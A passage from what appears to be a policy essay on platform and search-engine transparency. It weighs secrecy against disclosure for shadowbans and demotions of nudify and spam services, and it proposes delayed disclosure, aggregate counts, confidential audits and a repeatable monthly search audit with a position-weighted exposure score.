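The strongest argument for secrecy is that operators adapt. If X told a promoter which phrase had triggered its filter, the promoter's next post would use a different one. Something similar may already have happened with Grok, when X publicly banned bikinis and users then asked for other revealing clothes. The technology blog Techdirt made the objection more generally after the Mekić ruling, which it said forces sites to explain their decisions to trolls. Spammers can also open a new account as soon as they get a notice.

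Publishing the names of the nudify sites Google demotes would cause another problem, because people could use the list to find them. Several researchers in this field withhold the names of the sites they study for that reason.

Leerssen thinks companies exaggerate the first danger. Outsiders can't easily test the companies' claims, and secrecy spares the companies bad press. He thinks they should have to show publicly that a shadowban is necessary. Professional promoters need a notice less than anyone else, since they can see from their affiliate links when the clicks stop. Owners who have done nothing wrong seldom watch their traffic so closely.

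The Digital Services Act currently bundles the parts of a notice together, but companies could separate them. Leerssen suggests that in sensitive cases a notice without a full explanation would still be valuable. X could tell an affiliate that it had restricted an account under its rule on intimate images, and where to appeal, without revealing which words had triggered the filter.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in 2026. The judges read X's unredacted notes and considered, section by section, what harm disclosure would do. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that they rejected most of X's claims, including those about its spam filter, because X described only general risks. They let X withhold employees' names and give only the day of each automated action, since exact times could show bots how fast X's systems respond.

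The public can do with less detail than the person affected. Three arrangements would give it some information without advertising the services.

- **Delayed disclosure:** A search engine could publish the names of demoted sites after a year, when many of the addresses would be out of use. The delay would not make a list harmless, because new services use the names of defunct ones to attract customers. Names are better shared with researchers than published.
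- **Aggregate counts:** Companies could report how many sites they demoted, how many owners appealed and how many won. The number of demoted sites says little by itself, since one operator can own dozens. The share of all search clicks that went to nudify services would be more informative.
- **Confidential audits:** An auditor or approved researcher could see the list and the clicks under a duty of secrecy, and publish only conclusions. The Digital Services Act already provides for both, but Trujillo and colleagues cite investigations that found widespread obstacles when researchers asked platforms for data.

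All three depend on the company's own records, so someone outside also needs to look at what users actually see.

### A check that outsiders can repeat

Some scholars use the term "observability" for continuously monitoring what platforms do, in the public interest, instead of relying on descriptions of their algorithms. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, calls this a more meaningful path to accountability. For search engines, researchers could start by repeating a fixed set of searches every month.

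Digitalt Ansvar's audit, which ran the same search on three engines, is a good model. The organisation did not publish the list of sites, but journalists can ask to see the data. The audit's main weakness is that it used a single search phrase.

A stronger version could use 30 phrases in three groups of ten. One group would look for nudify tools, from the most familiar name to rare synonyms, and another for finished fakes. The third would contain searches that should lead to lawful pages, such as sex education, adult performers' own sites and help for victims. If a support page disappears from the first page of results on one search engine but not the others, researchers could ask the company whether it was wrongly demoted.

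The researchers would keep 20 of the phrases the same and replace the other ten each month. If results improved for the old phrases but not for the new ones, the search engine would probably have blocked particular words without dealing with the services. The phrases should stay private, or companies could clean up only those searches.

Counting results isn't enough, because a link in first place gets far more clicks than one in fortieth. A simple score gives more weight to higher positions:

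> exposure = sum of 1 ÷ position, for every result that leads to a harm service

Suppose each link to a nudify site is weighted by one divided by its place in the search results. Links in the top three places would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.33, or about 1.8, while ten links in places 31 to 40 would score about 0.3 in total. The weights are only a rough guess at how people click, but a score like this would have shown whether Google's results improved between the two Danish audits, when the number of links rose but they appeared lower in the results.

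Researchers would also search for the exact address of each site on a private list. The search should still return a demoted site but not a de-indexed one. They would check that each site was still online, so that they didn't credit a search engine with a shutdown by somebody else.

The work is affordable. Searching for 30 phrases on three search engines in four countries, with the filters on and off, would take 720 searches a month and return 7,200 first-page results. Most would be the same as the month before. If one in five were new and took a minute to classify, the job would take 24 hours a month. It would need funding for years, though, and reading about abuse is unpleasant. Checking text before opening any images would spare the staff some of it.

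Such a check covers only what a fresh browser displays. Search engines adjust results to the user, and social media feeds vary so much between people that researchers would need volunteers to share what they see. Some classifications would also be wrong, especially for general photo editors and for images whose subjects may have consented.

The check's main limitation is that it measures how visible the sites are, not how many people visit them. Researchers could ask Google or Microsoft for the monthly number of clicks to the sites on their private list, as a single total without information about users. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to request such data. If the total fell by half while the sites' overall traffic stayed the same, most of the people who no longer arrived through search would have found another way to the sites.
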